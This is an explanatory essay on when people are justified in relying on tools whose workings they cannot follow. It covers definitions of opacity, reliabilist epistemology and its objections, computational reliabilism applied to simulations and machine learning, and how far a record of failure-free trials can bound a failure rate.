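# Trusting a tool without knowing how it works: evidence from behaviour and arguments from design

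## What it means for a tool to be opaque

A tool is opaque to a person who does not know, or cannot follow, the steps that produce its output. It is transparent to a person who can follow and check those steps. A single step in a piece of reasoning can also be opaque or transparent. People routinely rely on opaque tools, and epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have to explain when people are right to do so.

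A toaster is about the simplest example of an opaque tool. Most owners know that bread goes in and toast comes out but never learn what happens in between, though they could find out in an evening with a screwdriver and a school physics book. They leave the toaster as a black box, a thing they know only by its inputs and outputs, and spend the time on something else. This is often sensible, because an owner who knows what they don't understand, and roughly how long it would take to learn, can come back to it if the toaster starts to malfunction. Hiring an accountant or a car mechanic saves far more time in the same way, but an accountant or mechanic can notice how little the customer knows and profit from it.

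Even so, the toaster's owner knows something about how it works. Someone who knew nothing about toasters would have only its past performance to go on, and that record alone wouldn't rule out the toaster producing ice cream one day. Any adult can rule that out, because they know that a toaster heats, draws its power from the wall and contains no milk. The toaster is therefore better described as a grey box than a black box. General knowledge of physics excludes bizarre failures but not ordinary ones, such as a burnt slice, a stuck lever or a fire, and it doesn't tell the owner how often to expect those. It also excludes more for some tools than for others, so most people can set tighter limits on what a toaster might do to bread than on what a new drug might do to a liver.

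### Opaque to whom

Most philosophers start from the definition Humphreys (2009) gives in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Opacity is therefore relative to a person and a time. The same toaster can be opaque to its owner and transparent to the engineer who designed it, and it can become transparent to the owner if they take it apart and learn how it works.

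Humphreys adds a stronger notion, on which a process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He had in mind simulations that run through so many calculations, so fast, that no person or team could reproduce them. In his 2004 book he had already complained that most steps in such a process are closed to "direct inspection and verification", a remark quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026). *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out that this impossibility is practical rather than logical, since it depends on the agent's limited time, money and computing power. A large climate simulation is opaque to everybody in both senses, while a toaster is opaque to its owner only in the weaker one.

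Whether a tool counts as opaque depends largely on whose ignorance matters. When Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applied the idea of opacity to large language models, one reader objected that he did not know how his refrigerator or his mountain bike worked either. Schliesser answered that opacity is relative to the responsible agent, so the verdict depends on circumstances. Another reader proposed testing whether the relevant experts can trace a failure to its cause. By that test, a refrigerator is hardly opaque. The two answers address different questions. The experts' test settles whether anyone could explain the refrigerator, but its owner may still have no explanation to rely on.

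Both answers define opacity by what some person lacks. Accounts in Humphreys's tradition attribute it to the agent's lack of skill, bad working practice, or the limits of human nature. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity, particularly in simulations and machine learning, has none of these sources. If he is right, training better experts will not always help.

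In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) treat the relevant elements of a process as the steps of a justification, and they distinguish two ways of failing to know those steps. An agent may lack access to them, for instance because a computer generates and discards its intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. Or the agent may have a complete record but be unable to survey it, meaning to check every step against the rules in the time available. A printout of ten billion correct additions, for example, is fully accessible but too long to survey. Read literally, their final definition of opacity requires both failures, so the printout would not count as opaque, but their discussion suggests that either is enough. They also defend a view they call computational reliabilism, on which a reliable simulation can justify belief in results that nobody can survey.

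What counts as a step also depends on what the agent already knows. Durán and Formanek give the example of a programmer who writes, in machine code, a program that only prints a greeting. If she understands the half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits, she may take its result as justified without working through the circuit again. Humphreys makes the same point about proofs, where a line that one reader needs may be too trivial for another reader to count as a step.

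Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, questions which steps of a process count as relevant. If the steps are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at the end of each year, they are plainly relevant, but a scientist can read them off the output, so the simulation is no longer opaque. If the steps are small, such as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Which steps matter depends on the inquirer's aim, and Humphreys leaves that open. Someone deciding whether to rely on a tool has a definite aim, so for them a step is relevant if an error in it could make the tool fail at its job.

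Beisbart also argues that checking a simulation is not enough to make it transparent. He imagines a scientist, Susan, who knows and has verified every relevant computation in a simulation. She may still not understand why a variable passed 1 at a given step, or what would have happened if one calculation had gone wrong. He therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. Treating opacity as a matter of degree seems right, since hardly anyone knows everything about any tool. Susan's inability to say what would have happened also matters for reliance, because a user who cannot say what a tool would do under slightly different conditions has little basis for relying on it when conditions change.

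### One tool, several levels

A tool can be transparent at one level and opaque at another. Take a simple spam filter of the kind that learns from mail its user has already sorted. For each word, the program counts how often it turns up in spam and how often in ordinary mail. When a new message arrives, the program starts from the general odds that a message is spam and multiplies them by one ratio for each word:

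odds of spam = prior odds × (frequency of word 1 in spam ÷ frequency in ordinary mail) × (the same ratio for word 2) × …

In a naive Bayes spam filter, a word that appears in 4% of spam and 1% of ordinary mail multiplies the odds that a message is spam by four. The filter treats words as if they occurred independently of each other, which is false but often does little harm. Anyone who knows some probability theory can follow the method and see why it should work. But the table the filter learns may hold tens of thousands of ratios, and although each one is easy to interpret, nobody can predict from reading them which ordinary messages the filter will mark as spam. More powerful filters have a wider gap between how well people understand the method and how well they understand what it has learned. A support vector machine separates spam from ordinary mail by solving a well-understood optimisation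 problem, but the dividing line it finds can be too complicated for anyone to describe.

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022) distinguishes the transparency of an algorithm, of the code that realises it, and of a particular run on particular hardware and data. The spam filter's algorithm is largely transparent, and so is its code to a programmer who reads it. Most of the filter's opacity is in the particular run, where last month's mail has changed the table.

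Beisbart draws the levels differently for simulations. A run of the British climate model HadCM3 gave a rise in average sea level of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. One could explain that figure by the physics of the computer's circuits, by the arithmetic the program carried out, or by the starting climate and the laws built into the model. The first two explanations are far too long for anyone to know. A scientist can know the third, provided they have grounds for believing that the computer solved the model's equations accurately. So a good explanation at one level can rest on an assumption about the levels below.

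Good design does not remove these layers. Durán and Formanek discuss a claim by Julian Newman that well-built software is not opaque, because its modular structure lets people find and correct mistakes. They reply that modular structure works partly by hiding details. A programmer who uses a module does not have to see its details, and good practice often keeps them hidden. The programmer is like the toaster owner, except that someone else has chosen which details to hide.

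Transparent arguments can also contain opaque steps. Suppose a painter wants to know how high a five-metre ladder will reach when it leans at 75 degrees. She writes the height as 5 × sin 75°, gets 0.9659 for sin 75° from a calculator, and multiplies to get 4.83 metres. She can justify every step except the calculator's value for sin 75°. That step is a grey box, only partly opaque to her, because she knows from school that the sine of 75 degrees lies between the sine of 60 degrees, about 0.87, and 1. The true height must therefore be between 4.3 and 5 metres whatever the calculator displays, which limits the harm a wrong value could do.

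A much larger example is the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Appel and Haken needed a computer to establish a property of more than a thousand configurations, which no human could do by hand in a reasonable time. As Beisbart recounts, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians cannot survey the proof, while Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken did survey every configuration, with the computer's help. The painter has outside limits on her one opaque line, but a reader of the four-colour proof has no such limits, because a single bad configuration could break the argument.

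### Trust and reliance

The word "trust" can mean either trust proper or mere reliance, which philosophers usually keep apart. Annette Baier drew this distinction in the 1980s. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* illustrates it with a lecturer who notices that a colleague walks past the door at five to noon each day and starts to treat this as the signal to go to class. If the colleague stays at home one day, the lecturer may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock, the lecturer could fairly feel betrayed. On Baier's view only people can betray us, so we can rely on a toaster but cannot trust it.

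Nguyen disagrees, and takes it seriously when climbers speak of trusting a rope or earthquake survivors speak of being betrayed by the ground. Nguyen holds that one form of trust is an attitude of not questioning that a thing will do what we count on it to do. A walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground with every step, but tests it first, and so does not trust it. Trust of this kind is usually limited to some function, as when a patient trusts a doctor about medicine but not about jazz. *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't* (Tallant, 2019) also argues that people really do trust inanimate objects, against what Tallant regards as the orthodox view.

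They may well be right about the psychology. But a person can trust, in Nguyen's sense, without good evidence, or fail to trust despite having it. A toddler eats whatever a parent hands over without having any reasons to trust it. A beginner on a climbing wall may have every reason to think the rope is sound and still be unable to stop worrying about it. Evidence bears more directly on reliance, which means acting in a way that will turn out badly if the tool fails. From here on, "trusting" a tool means relying on it, whatever the user's state of mind.

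Nguyen's example of climbers also shows that knowing the manufacturer is honest and careful does little to help a climber with an old rope. The climber needs to know whether that rope will hold after the use and abuse it has had.

### What the tool is supposed to do

Whether reliance on a tool is justified depends on what it is relied on for. A specification states what a tool must do and what it must never do. For a toaster, it might require a brown slice within three minutes and forbid a fire or an electrically live casing. These two parts need separate treatment because a household can tolerate a pale slice every week but not a fire every ten years. A specification may also be wrong or incomplete. Durán and Formanek describe how people who build simulations compare the software with the model it is meant to implement, then separately compare its results with the world, with the intended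 use in mind. A program can implement its model correctly and still give results that don't match the world well enough for that use.

Reliability is the probability that a tool meets its specification under stated conditions of use. These conditions include the range and frequency of the tool's inputs and surroundings, and they affect reliability more than people tend to expect. For example, two neighbouring households might have identical toasters that fail on one in a thousand factory-cut slices and one in twenty thick, hand-cut slices. If 2% of the slices in the first household are hand-cut, its failure rate is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about one slice in 500. If 80% are hand-cut in the second, its failure rate is 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.05, or about one in 25. A reliability figure without its conditions of use is close to meaningless, and a tool that works well for one household may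 not work well for its neighbour.

There are two ways to argue that a tool will meet its specification. One uses black-box evidence, which comes only from the tool's inputs and outputs. For example, a toaster may have browned several thousand slices in ten years without ever catching fire. The other is a design argument, which is based on how the tool works. In a simple pop-up toaster, an electromagnet holds the bread down until a timer cuts the current to the magnet. A spring then lifts the bread and switches off the heating elements, so no slice should stay in long enough to burn. Studying this mechanism also reveals a danger that ten years of toasting thin slices would not, which is that a thick slice can jam, hold the carriage down and leave the elements on. But the design argument depends on the spring still working, and the ten years of toast are rather good evidence that it does.

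## Whether justified belief requires knowing how a source works

Black-box evidence and design arguments both give a person reasons for relying on a tool. Reliabilists hold that a belief can be justified even if the believer has no such reasons, as long as its source is reliable. If they are right, a toaster's owner may be justified in expecting toast without knowing how the toaster works or how often it has failed. Internalists disagree because they hold that a belief can be justified only by something the believer could find by reflection. The two sides argue mainly from principles and imagined cases, which can expose a bad rule for forming beliefs but can't establish how often a real toaster fails.

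### Goldman's process reliabilism

Alvin Goldman set out the standard version of reliabilism in a 1979 paper, "What Is Justified Belief?". He wanted to explain justification without using words like "evidence" or "rational", which already assume it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) illustrates his starting point with Arthur, who justifiably believes two things that together entail a third. If Arthur comes to believe the third out of wishful thinking, his belief isn't justified, even though he already had good grounds for it. So justification depends on how a belief came about. Wishful thinking and guesswork often produce false beliefs, while sight, memory and careful reasoning mostly produce true ones. Goldman concluded that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that yields a high proportion of true beliefs. He left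 the required proportion vague, except that it must be well above half and need not be 100%.

Inference needs an extra condition, because a good method gives bad results when someone applies it to false premises. Goldman therefore counts an inferred belief as justified if the premises were justified and the method is conditionally reliable, meaning it mostly leads from true premises to true conclusions. The painter's calculator is similar. It gives the correct sine of whatever angle she enters, but if her ladder leans at 65 degrees and she enters 75, she will overestimate how high it reaches by 30 centimetres. On Goldman's account, chains of inference start with processes such as perception, which don't take other beliefs as inputs.

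The best-known illustration of the view is an espresso machine. Linda Zagzebski objected that a good cup of espresso tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine, so it is hard to see why a true belief should be worth more for having come from a reliable process. In a passage that Durán and Formanek quote, Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, reply that the owner of a reliable machine is more likely to get a good cup next time. If one machine makes good espresso 95% of the time and another 30% of the time, and each has just made a good cup, their owners' chances of a good cup tomorrow are 95% and 30%.

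Both owners have these chances whether or not they know which machine they own. Reliabilists want this result, but it makes their theory less useful to someone who is still deciding which machine to buy. A customer who has tasted one good cup from each machine can't follow the advice "rely on the reliable one" until she has some evidence about which one is reliable.

### Norman and Truetemp

Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism in 1980 with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City, with no accompanying image or experience. A reliable process produced the belief, but as far as Norman can tell, it is a hunch. BonJour says that Norman isn't justified in holding it, and many readers agree.

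In Keith Lehrer's 1990 example, a surgeon implants a tiny thermometer and computer in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him. The device gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature, which he accepts without wondering where they come from or checking them against an ordinary thermometer. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows what the temperature is. Truetemp is in a worse position than the toaster's owner because he doesn't know that the device exists.

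Goldman later tried to explain why people judge Norman as they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed that people build up mental lists of processes they have found reliable or unreliable, then judge a belief by whether its source is on one of the lists or closely resembles something that is. Clairvoyance resembles extrasensory perception, which most people distrust, so they call Norman's belief unjustified even though the story stipulates that his power works. This explanation seems plausible. It also makes track records relevant again, since people compile their lists by noticing which processes have worked, but the person judging Norman has this record and Norman does not.

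Jack Lyons instead adds a condition to reliabilism. In his view, a belief that doesn't rest on inference is justified only if it comes from a "primal system", whose workings the person can't observe by introspection and which developed through a mixture of learning and innate constraints. Eyesight qualifies, but Norman's clairvoyance doesn't if he acquired it last week from radioactive waste. Most beliefs people form by looking therefore still count as justified, but the condition does little to justify beliefs based on instruments. A driver can see where the needle on her petrol gauge points, but she has to infer how much petrol is in the tank, and for that she needs some reason to think the gauge is accurate.

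Many reliabilists also require that the believer has no defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a belief or its source. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* includes this requirement in its basic statement of the view. BonJour stipulated that Norman has no evidence either way, so strictly speaking Norman has no defeaters. Most adults who suddenly found themselves with a belief about the President's whereabouts would have many reasons to doubt it.

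The verdicts alone deserve little weight, because Swain, Alexander and Weinberg reported in 2008 that people's willingness to credit Truetemp with knowledge depended on which other case they had just read. But these cases also raise a practical problem that doesn't depend on what "justified" means. If Norman also has a dozen ordinary hunches, he can't tell them apart from the clairvoyant belief, and if he accepted whatever popped into his head, he would accept them all.

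In another much-discussed case, beliefs seem justified even though their source is unreliable. A demon deceives people about everything around them, but their experiences are exactly like ours. Because their senses are unreliable, simple reliabilism implies that their beliefs are unjustified, even though they use their senses as carefully as anyone else. Some reliabilists answer that "reliable" can mean reliable in our world or in the victims' world, and that we call the victims justified because we mean reliable in our world.

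A smoke alarm can raise the same issue as the demon case. Someone might buy a well-reviewed alarm and test it every month, only for it to fail in a fire because of a hidden defect. The alarm's unreliability affects whether the household wakes up, but the buyer was still reasonable to trust it when they went to sleep, given the evidence they had.

### Which process to count

Goldman's theory also needs to say which process produced a belief, which is hard. Suppose a driver parks an old car on a hill, reads the petrol gauge and concludes that the tank is half full. The process could be described as reading a petrol gauge, which perhaps produces a true belief 97% of the time. It could also be described as reading this particular ageing gauge, which may be right 90% of the time, or as reading it on a steep slope, where the petrol runs to one end of the tank and the gauge may be right only half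 the time. If the process is described as reading this gauge on this hill at 8.14 this morning, it happened only once, so its success rate is either 100% or zero.

Her belief seems justified under some of these descriptions and unjustified under others, although nothing about the driver or the car has changed. This is the generality problem. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that a solution must meet three conditions, which lecture notes from Ankara University summarise. It must pick out the relevant type of process on principle rather than case by case, the reliability of that type must match how justified the belief seems, and it must stay true to the spirit of reliabilism. They thought the prospects of finding such a solution were bleak.

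Someone choosing a tool has an easier task than someone defining justification. She knows roughly where she will use the tool, so she can work out which descriptions matter. If she always parks on hills, she needs to know how the gauge performs on hills. A narrow description fits her situation more closely but usually comes with fewer observations. Still, she only has to avoid lumping together conditions in which the tool behaves very differently, and doesn't have to find the one correct description.

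People do sometimes judge an expensive tool by its results in a setting different from their own. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. It had a good reputation in the United States, although journalists found some of the claims about it exaggerated. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched the local clinicians' best judgement. A recommendation that differs from a clinician's isn't always wrong, but a Danish hospital couldn't rely on American results to predict how the program would do in Denmark.

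### The driver who read only the gauge

Jonathan Vogel's objection, published in 2000, is about how easily a reliabilist can come to believe that a source is reliable. It concerns a driver called Roxanne. As Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, describes her, Roxanne has never bothered to find out whether her petrol gauge is accurate. It is in fact accurate, but she has no justification for believing that it is or that it isn't. She then reasons as follows:

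1. On Monday she sees that the gauge reads "full". Her eyesight is reliable, so this belief is justified.
2. She concludes that the tank is full. The gauge is reliable too, so according to reliabilism this belief is also justified.
3. She puts these beliefs together and deduces that the gauge was right on Monday.
4. On Tuesday the gauge reads "¼", and she deduces in the same way that it was right again. She carries on like this for another eight days.
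5. She now has a record of ten correct readings out of ten, and infers that the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne uses only perception, gauge-reading, deduction and induction. The reliabilist seems to accept all of these, and so seems to have to accept her conclusion. But Roxanne never checked what was in the tank. If the needle had been stuck, or had swung about at random, she would still have recorded ten readings as correct. The no-defeaters requirement doesn't help the reliabilist, because she has no reason to doubt the gauge.

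A little probability shows what went wrong. The same rule that updates the odds in a spam filter gives

odds that the gauge is accurate = prior odds × (probability of ten matches if it is accurate ÷ probability of ten matches if it is faulty)

Roxanne compares each reading with a belief she took from that same reading, so the probability of a match is 1 whether the gauge is accurate or faulty. Even ten years of matches would not change the odds that the gauge is accurate.

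Now suppose that she fills up when the gauge reads "¼". If her tank holds 50 litres, the pump should deliver about 37.5 litres. Suppose also that an accurate gauge would pass this test 95% of the time and a faulty one 20% of the time, and that the tests are independent. Three passes would then multiply the odds that the gauge is accurate by 0.95³ ÷ 0.2³, or about 107. They would be better evidence of its accuracy than any number of days spent only reading the gauge. Beddor (2026) argues more generally in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* that Bayesian methods, which treat belief as a matter of probability, can solve some of the most pressing problems for reliabilism.

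Stewart Cohen's version from 2002 doesn't need a track record. A father in a shop sees a table that looks red and concludes that it is red. His son worries that it might be a white table under a red light. The father replies that the table is red, so it can't be a white table under a red light. The reasoning is valid, but it shouldn't reassure the son, because a white table under a red light would have looked the same.

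Cohen argued that any theory of knowledge, not just reliabilism, has to deal with one of two difficulties. If a source can give knowledge only to someone who already knows that it is reliable, it is hard to see how anyone could gain knowledge in the first place, because they would have to learn of its reliability from another source, which they would also need to know is reliable. But if people can gain knowledge from a source without first knowing that it is reliable, they can seemingly use it to establish its own reliability, as Roxanne does.

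Some philosophers, including James Van Cleve, accept that knowledge can be this easy, because they think the alternative is scepticism. Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, finds recent attempts to accept it inadequate and argues that they suffer from a general form of circularity. Jonathan Weisberg rejects Roxanne's type of reasoning on grounds unrelated to reliabilism. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, reply that banning all such reasoning goes too far, and that some modest restrictions from an older debate in the philosophy of science are enough to block the objection. Scientists sometimes use one part of a theory to interpret the data they use to test another part. Clark Glymour, who described this practice in 1980 and also called it bootstrapping, required that the data could have counted against the hypothesis.

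The best reply for a reliabilist seems to be that Roxanne's last step, generalising from her gauge's record to its reliability, is not itself reliable. Generalising from a record is a good method when errors would have shown up in it, but Roxanne's record would have looked perfect whatever happened. Anyone who generalised from records like hers for many gauges would end up trusting the broken ones. The reliabilist can then say that Roxanne is justified in believing that her tank is full, but not in believing that her gauge is reliable. The dispute over whether she is justified even about the tank is the same as the one about Truetemp.

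Anyone keeping a track record of a tool needs to get the correct answers from somewhere other than the tool. Using a second device isn't enough. If Roxanne's car also has a digital fuel display wired to the same float in the tank, the needle and the display will show the same wrong level when the float sticks. The pump is a better check because a stuck float doesn't affect it.

### Computational reliabilism

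Scientists who use large simulations are somewhat in Roxanne's position, since they often can't follow the calculations and may be unable to directly observe what they simulate. Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism adopts Goldman's theory almost unchanged, with the simulation as the reliable process. They then ask how researchers can tell that a simulation is reliable, and name four sources of reliability.

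One source is verification and validation, Durán and Formanek's name for the separate checks on a simulation's program and its results that the first section described. Elsewhere in this report "verification" means mathematical proof, which is only part of what they have in mind. Their term also covers looking for mistakes in the input data and estimating the error introduced when a computer replaces smooth equations with small steps. Another source is the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, because programmers tend to keep only the techniques that work. Expert knowledge also counts, since experts choose the assumptions and know roughly what results to expect. Durán and Formanek consider it a weak source in most cases because it can be idiosyncratic, although climate scientists have to rely on it more where data are scarce.

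The remaining source is robustness analysis, which means looking for results that different models share. Durán and Formanek describe how Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy. One simulation represented individual people and their contacts. The other divided the population into areas connected by travel, and assumed that people within an area mixed evenly. The simulations predicted very similar peak times for the epidemic, although the fraction of the population affected was larger by 5% to 10% in the one with even mixing. Durán and Formanek take the agreement as good reason to believe the predicted timing.

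The agreement between the two simulations is some reason to trust their timing, but Roxanne's second fuel display should make us cautious. Ajelli and colleagues gave both simulations identical initial and boundary conditions. The agreement therefore suggests that the timing doesn't depend on how the models represent contacts between people. It doesn't show that the shared conditions were right, because an error in them would have affected both simulations.

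Goldman doesn't require a believer to have any justification for thinking that a process is reliable. Durán and Formanek agree that a researcher needn't justify each step of a simulation, but unlike Goldman they require reasons for thinking that the four sources are themselves reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may begin by scattering households at random. If the software that supplies the random numbers is faulty, the results are worthless, however good the rest of the program is. The researcher therefore needs a "retrospective reliability chain" that runs back from the result to the methods that support it, then to whatever supports those methods. In a footnote, Durán and Formanek ask where this chain ends, but say that they can't answer the question there.

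This extra demand makes their theory more useful than Goldman's to someone deciding what to rely on. Norman and Truetemp have nothing to put in the chain, and Roxanne has only the gauge. But the demand also makes the theory much less externalist than its name suggests, because it requires researchers to have reasons.

In his 2025 restatement, Durán extends the theory from simulations to algorithms in general, including machine learning, and contrasts it with transparency. A defender of transparency justifies an output by showing how the algorithm arrived at it. Durán instead looks for three kinds of "reliability indicators" outside the algorithm. Some concern technical performance, such as error rates and the handling of data. Others concern how well the algorithm incorporates established scientific concepts and theories. The rest are social, and include debate, replication and eventual acceptance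 or rejection by the relevant scientists. Durán adds that reliability covers how an algorithm would tend to perform over an appropriate range of cases, not just how it has performed so far.

Durán's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure that gives the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen non-criminal. Durán misreads this as about 95% of faces correctly classified. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy dropped to 48%, so it hadn't simply been memorising labels. Durán still argues that the network's outputs are unjustified, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws, courts and social circumstances, and Wu and Zhang didn't connect their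 two categories to any established research on crime.

Durán is right about the network, but the case is weaker as an argument against transparency. An explanation of which features the network used might well have exposed the problem, as he concedes in a footnote. The shuffled labels showed that the network had found some real difference between two piles of photographs, but not that the difference had anything to do with criminality. An obvious way to check that is to look at what the network responded to.

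The distinction between "outside" and "inside" is also unclear. Durán's indicators include the choice of architecture and the scientific theories that programmers build into the code, which nobody can assess from inputs and outputs alone. Computational reliabilism is therefore best understood as combining black-box evidence with design arguments. Durán admits that he has no general account of how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict, which is what a user with mixed evidence most needs to know.

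### Who answers for the instrument

Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that computational reliabilism describes current scientific practice well but leaves out something science needs. No member of a large research team can check everything the others do. Many social epistemologists conclude that science depends on trust in Baier's sense, since a colleague could betray the team by faking data. On this view, a scientist may rely on an instrument she doesn't understand because somebody else understands it and takes responsibility for it. Ronald Giere similarly pointed out that operating the Hubble Space Telescope involves many people and machines, but that one can usually work out who is doing their job badly.

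Koskinen argues that this arrangement breaks down when an instrument is opaque even to its developers. Her example is a small, colourful printed patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. When the patch appears in a photograph, image classifiers tend to label the scene as a toaster, whatever else is in it. A scientist will probably notice if a classifier calls a seagull a toaster, but may well miss an equally serious error that looks less silly. Nobody can take full and informed responsibility for the classifier, because nobody fully understands how it reaches its results.

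Scientists also rely on human minds, which are opaque too. Koskinen answers this objection by arguing that science doesn't accept claims on the basis of what went on in a scientist's head. A historian who remembers an event still has to produce evidence that other historians can examine. If a claim comes from an opaque classifier, there may be no separate public justification to examine.

Her objection seems stronger as a point about accountability than about justification. A team can publish its validation tests, and other teams can repeat them. That gives them a public argument for relying on the classifier under the conditions they tested, even if nobody can explain an individual output. The team can also take responsibility for choosing suitable tests, much as a drug company has to answer for a drug whose mechanism nobody knows. But answering for how the classifier behaves in untested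 conditions is much harder.

Koskinen agrees that opacity does no harm when scientists use a system only to suggest hypotheses and then test them by other means. One of Durán's examples fits this description. In 2020 a team using software from the company BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and scientists went on to test the drug itself, so nobody had to rely on the software alone.

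### The inspector's own eyes

Someone who takes a tool apart still relies on things that nobody has inspected. An engineer who dismantles Roxanne's gauge uses her own eyes to look at the float, her memory to keep track of her measurements, and a voltmeter she hasn't dismantled. If she had to inspect all of these first, she would need further instruments and would never reach the gauge.

Reliabilists can avoid this regress by denying that people can know something only if they are justified in believing it. Olsson explains in a bibliography of the subject that the regress arises from this assumption, since whatever justifies the belief then needs justifying as well. Durán and Formanek can't give this answer about their four sources, because they require researchers to justify those sources.

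Eyesight is a useful example of how much justification a belief needs. Suppose a woman believes there is a plate on her desk because she can see it. If a friend asks why she trusts her eyes, she might say they have always shown her a coherent world with few surprises. But she needs her memory to know that, and she can't check her memory without using her mind in some other way. Even so, her belief about the plate can't depend on a belief about her visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what she sees. People saw plates two hundred years ago without knowing anything about the visual cortex, and cats find their way around furniture without any theory of vision.

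What she learns about her visual cortex can still undermine her belief, though. Suppose she finds out that she has taken a drug that would make her see a plate whether or not there was one. If she thought before looking that a plate was 50% likely, she should still think so afterwards:

probability of a plate, given that she sees one = (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

She can't consistently believe this about the drug and remain certain of the plate. So people may rely on their eyes without any argument that eyes are reliable, as long as they stop when they get good evidence to the contrary. This requirement is weaker than the one internalists usually set and stronger than that of simple reliabilism. The permission doesn't extend automatically to a new instrument, because adults have compared what they see with what they touch many thousands of times but have made no such comparisons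 for a gauge they bought yesterday.

The regress is a problem for the person who relies on a tool rather than for the tool itself. Suppose a program derives theorems from the Peano axioms, a standard set of axioms for arithmetic. It can print true statements without having any beliefs about its own reliability. But a mathematician who relies on those statements assumes that the programmer entered the axioms correctly, that the processor didn't malfunction and that she is reading the notation properly. These assumptions can be false even if she can follow every line of the proof.

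The regress applies equally to someone who never opens the tool, because Roxanne needs her eyes and memory to compare the gauge with the pump. It therefore gives no reason to prefer either black-box evidence or inspection over the other. Both kinds of check are better when what the person relies on to make them is unlikely to fail along with the tool. For example, the engineer's eyesight may be poor, but that wouldn't cause a float to stick.

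## What a record of past success can show

Suppose a household has toasted 1,000 slices of bread without a fire. Someone watched every slice and would have noticed a fire, whereas Roxanne read only her petrol gauge and so could not have noticed if it was wrong. The household wants to know how often the toaster might start a fire.

Let p be the probability that any one slice causes a fire. If p is the same for every slice, and what happens to one slice has no effect on the others, then the chance that n slices in a row pass safely is (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, a run of 1,000 safe slices would have a probability of about 0.00004, so the household can be fairly sure that its toaster isn't that bad. At p = 0.01%, the same run would have a probability of about 90%, so the record does nothing to exclude that rate. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would produce such a clean run only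 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 slices, this gives 0.299%, or about one slice in 334. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n when n is larger than about 30. A clean record therefore rules out a failure rate only if it is long enough that we would expect about three failures at that rate.

This is weaker than most people expect. If the household toasts two slices a day, one fire in 334 slices would mean a fire every five or six months. Ten years without a fire would lower the limit to about one fire every three years and four months. To rule out an average of one fire every ten years, the household would have to go thirty years without one.

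The 5% is also easy to misread. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence of this kind means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of a clean run would be at most 5%. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the toaster's rate is below the limit. Suppose half the toasters in a batch never start fires and half do so on 0.3% of slices. After 1,000 safe slices, the household's toaster has a 5% chance of being one of the dangerous ones. If 99% of the batch were dangerous, that chance would still be 83%.

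### The chance for the next slice

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how likely the next trial is to fail, given a record of earlier ones. He assumed that before the first trial every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the next one fails is the average of p, weighted by how well each value fits the record:

probability that the next trial fails = ∫p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

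Statisticians call this the rule of succession. For the toaster it gives 1/1002, or about 0.1%, a third of the 0.3% limit. The two figures don't conflict, because someone betting on the next slice needs one probability averaged over all the rates the toaster might have, while someone deciding whether the toaster is safe to sell needs to know how high the rate could plausibly be. Laplace's assumption also gives almost the same upper limit as the 3/n calculation, and Zhao and colleagues note that the number of trials needed to support a given limit differs by just one.

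The 1/1002 chance of failure applies to only one slice, and the household will make many more. On Laplace's assumption, the probability that the next 1,000 slices all pass safely is 1001/2001, or about one half. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive a similar result for software that runs continuously. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer started with no opinion about it, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t), which is only one half when t equals t₀.

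Littlewood and Strigini also apply the rule of succession to methods of building software. If a company has used a method ten times and every product was reliable enough, the rule gives a probability of 11/12 that the next one will be. A one-in-twelve chance that it won't be is much too high for an aircraft, and few companies have completed even ten comparable projects.

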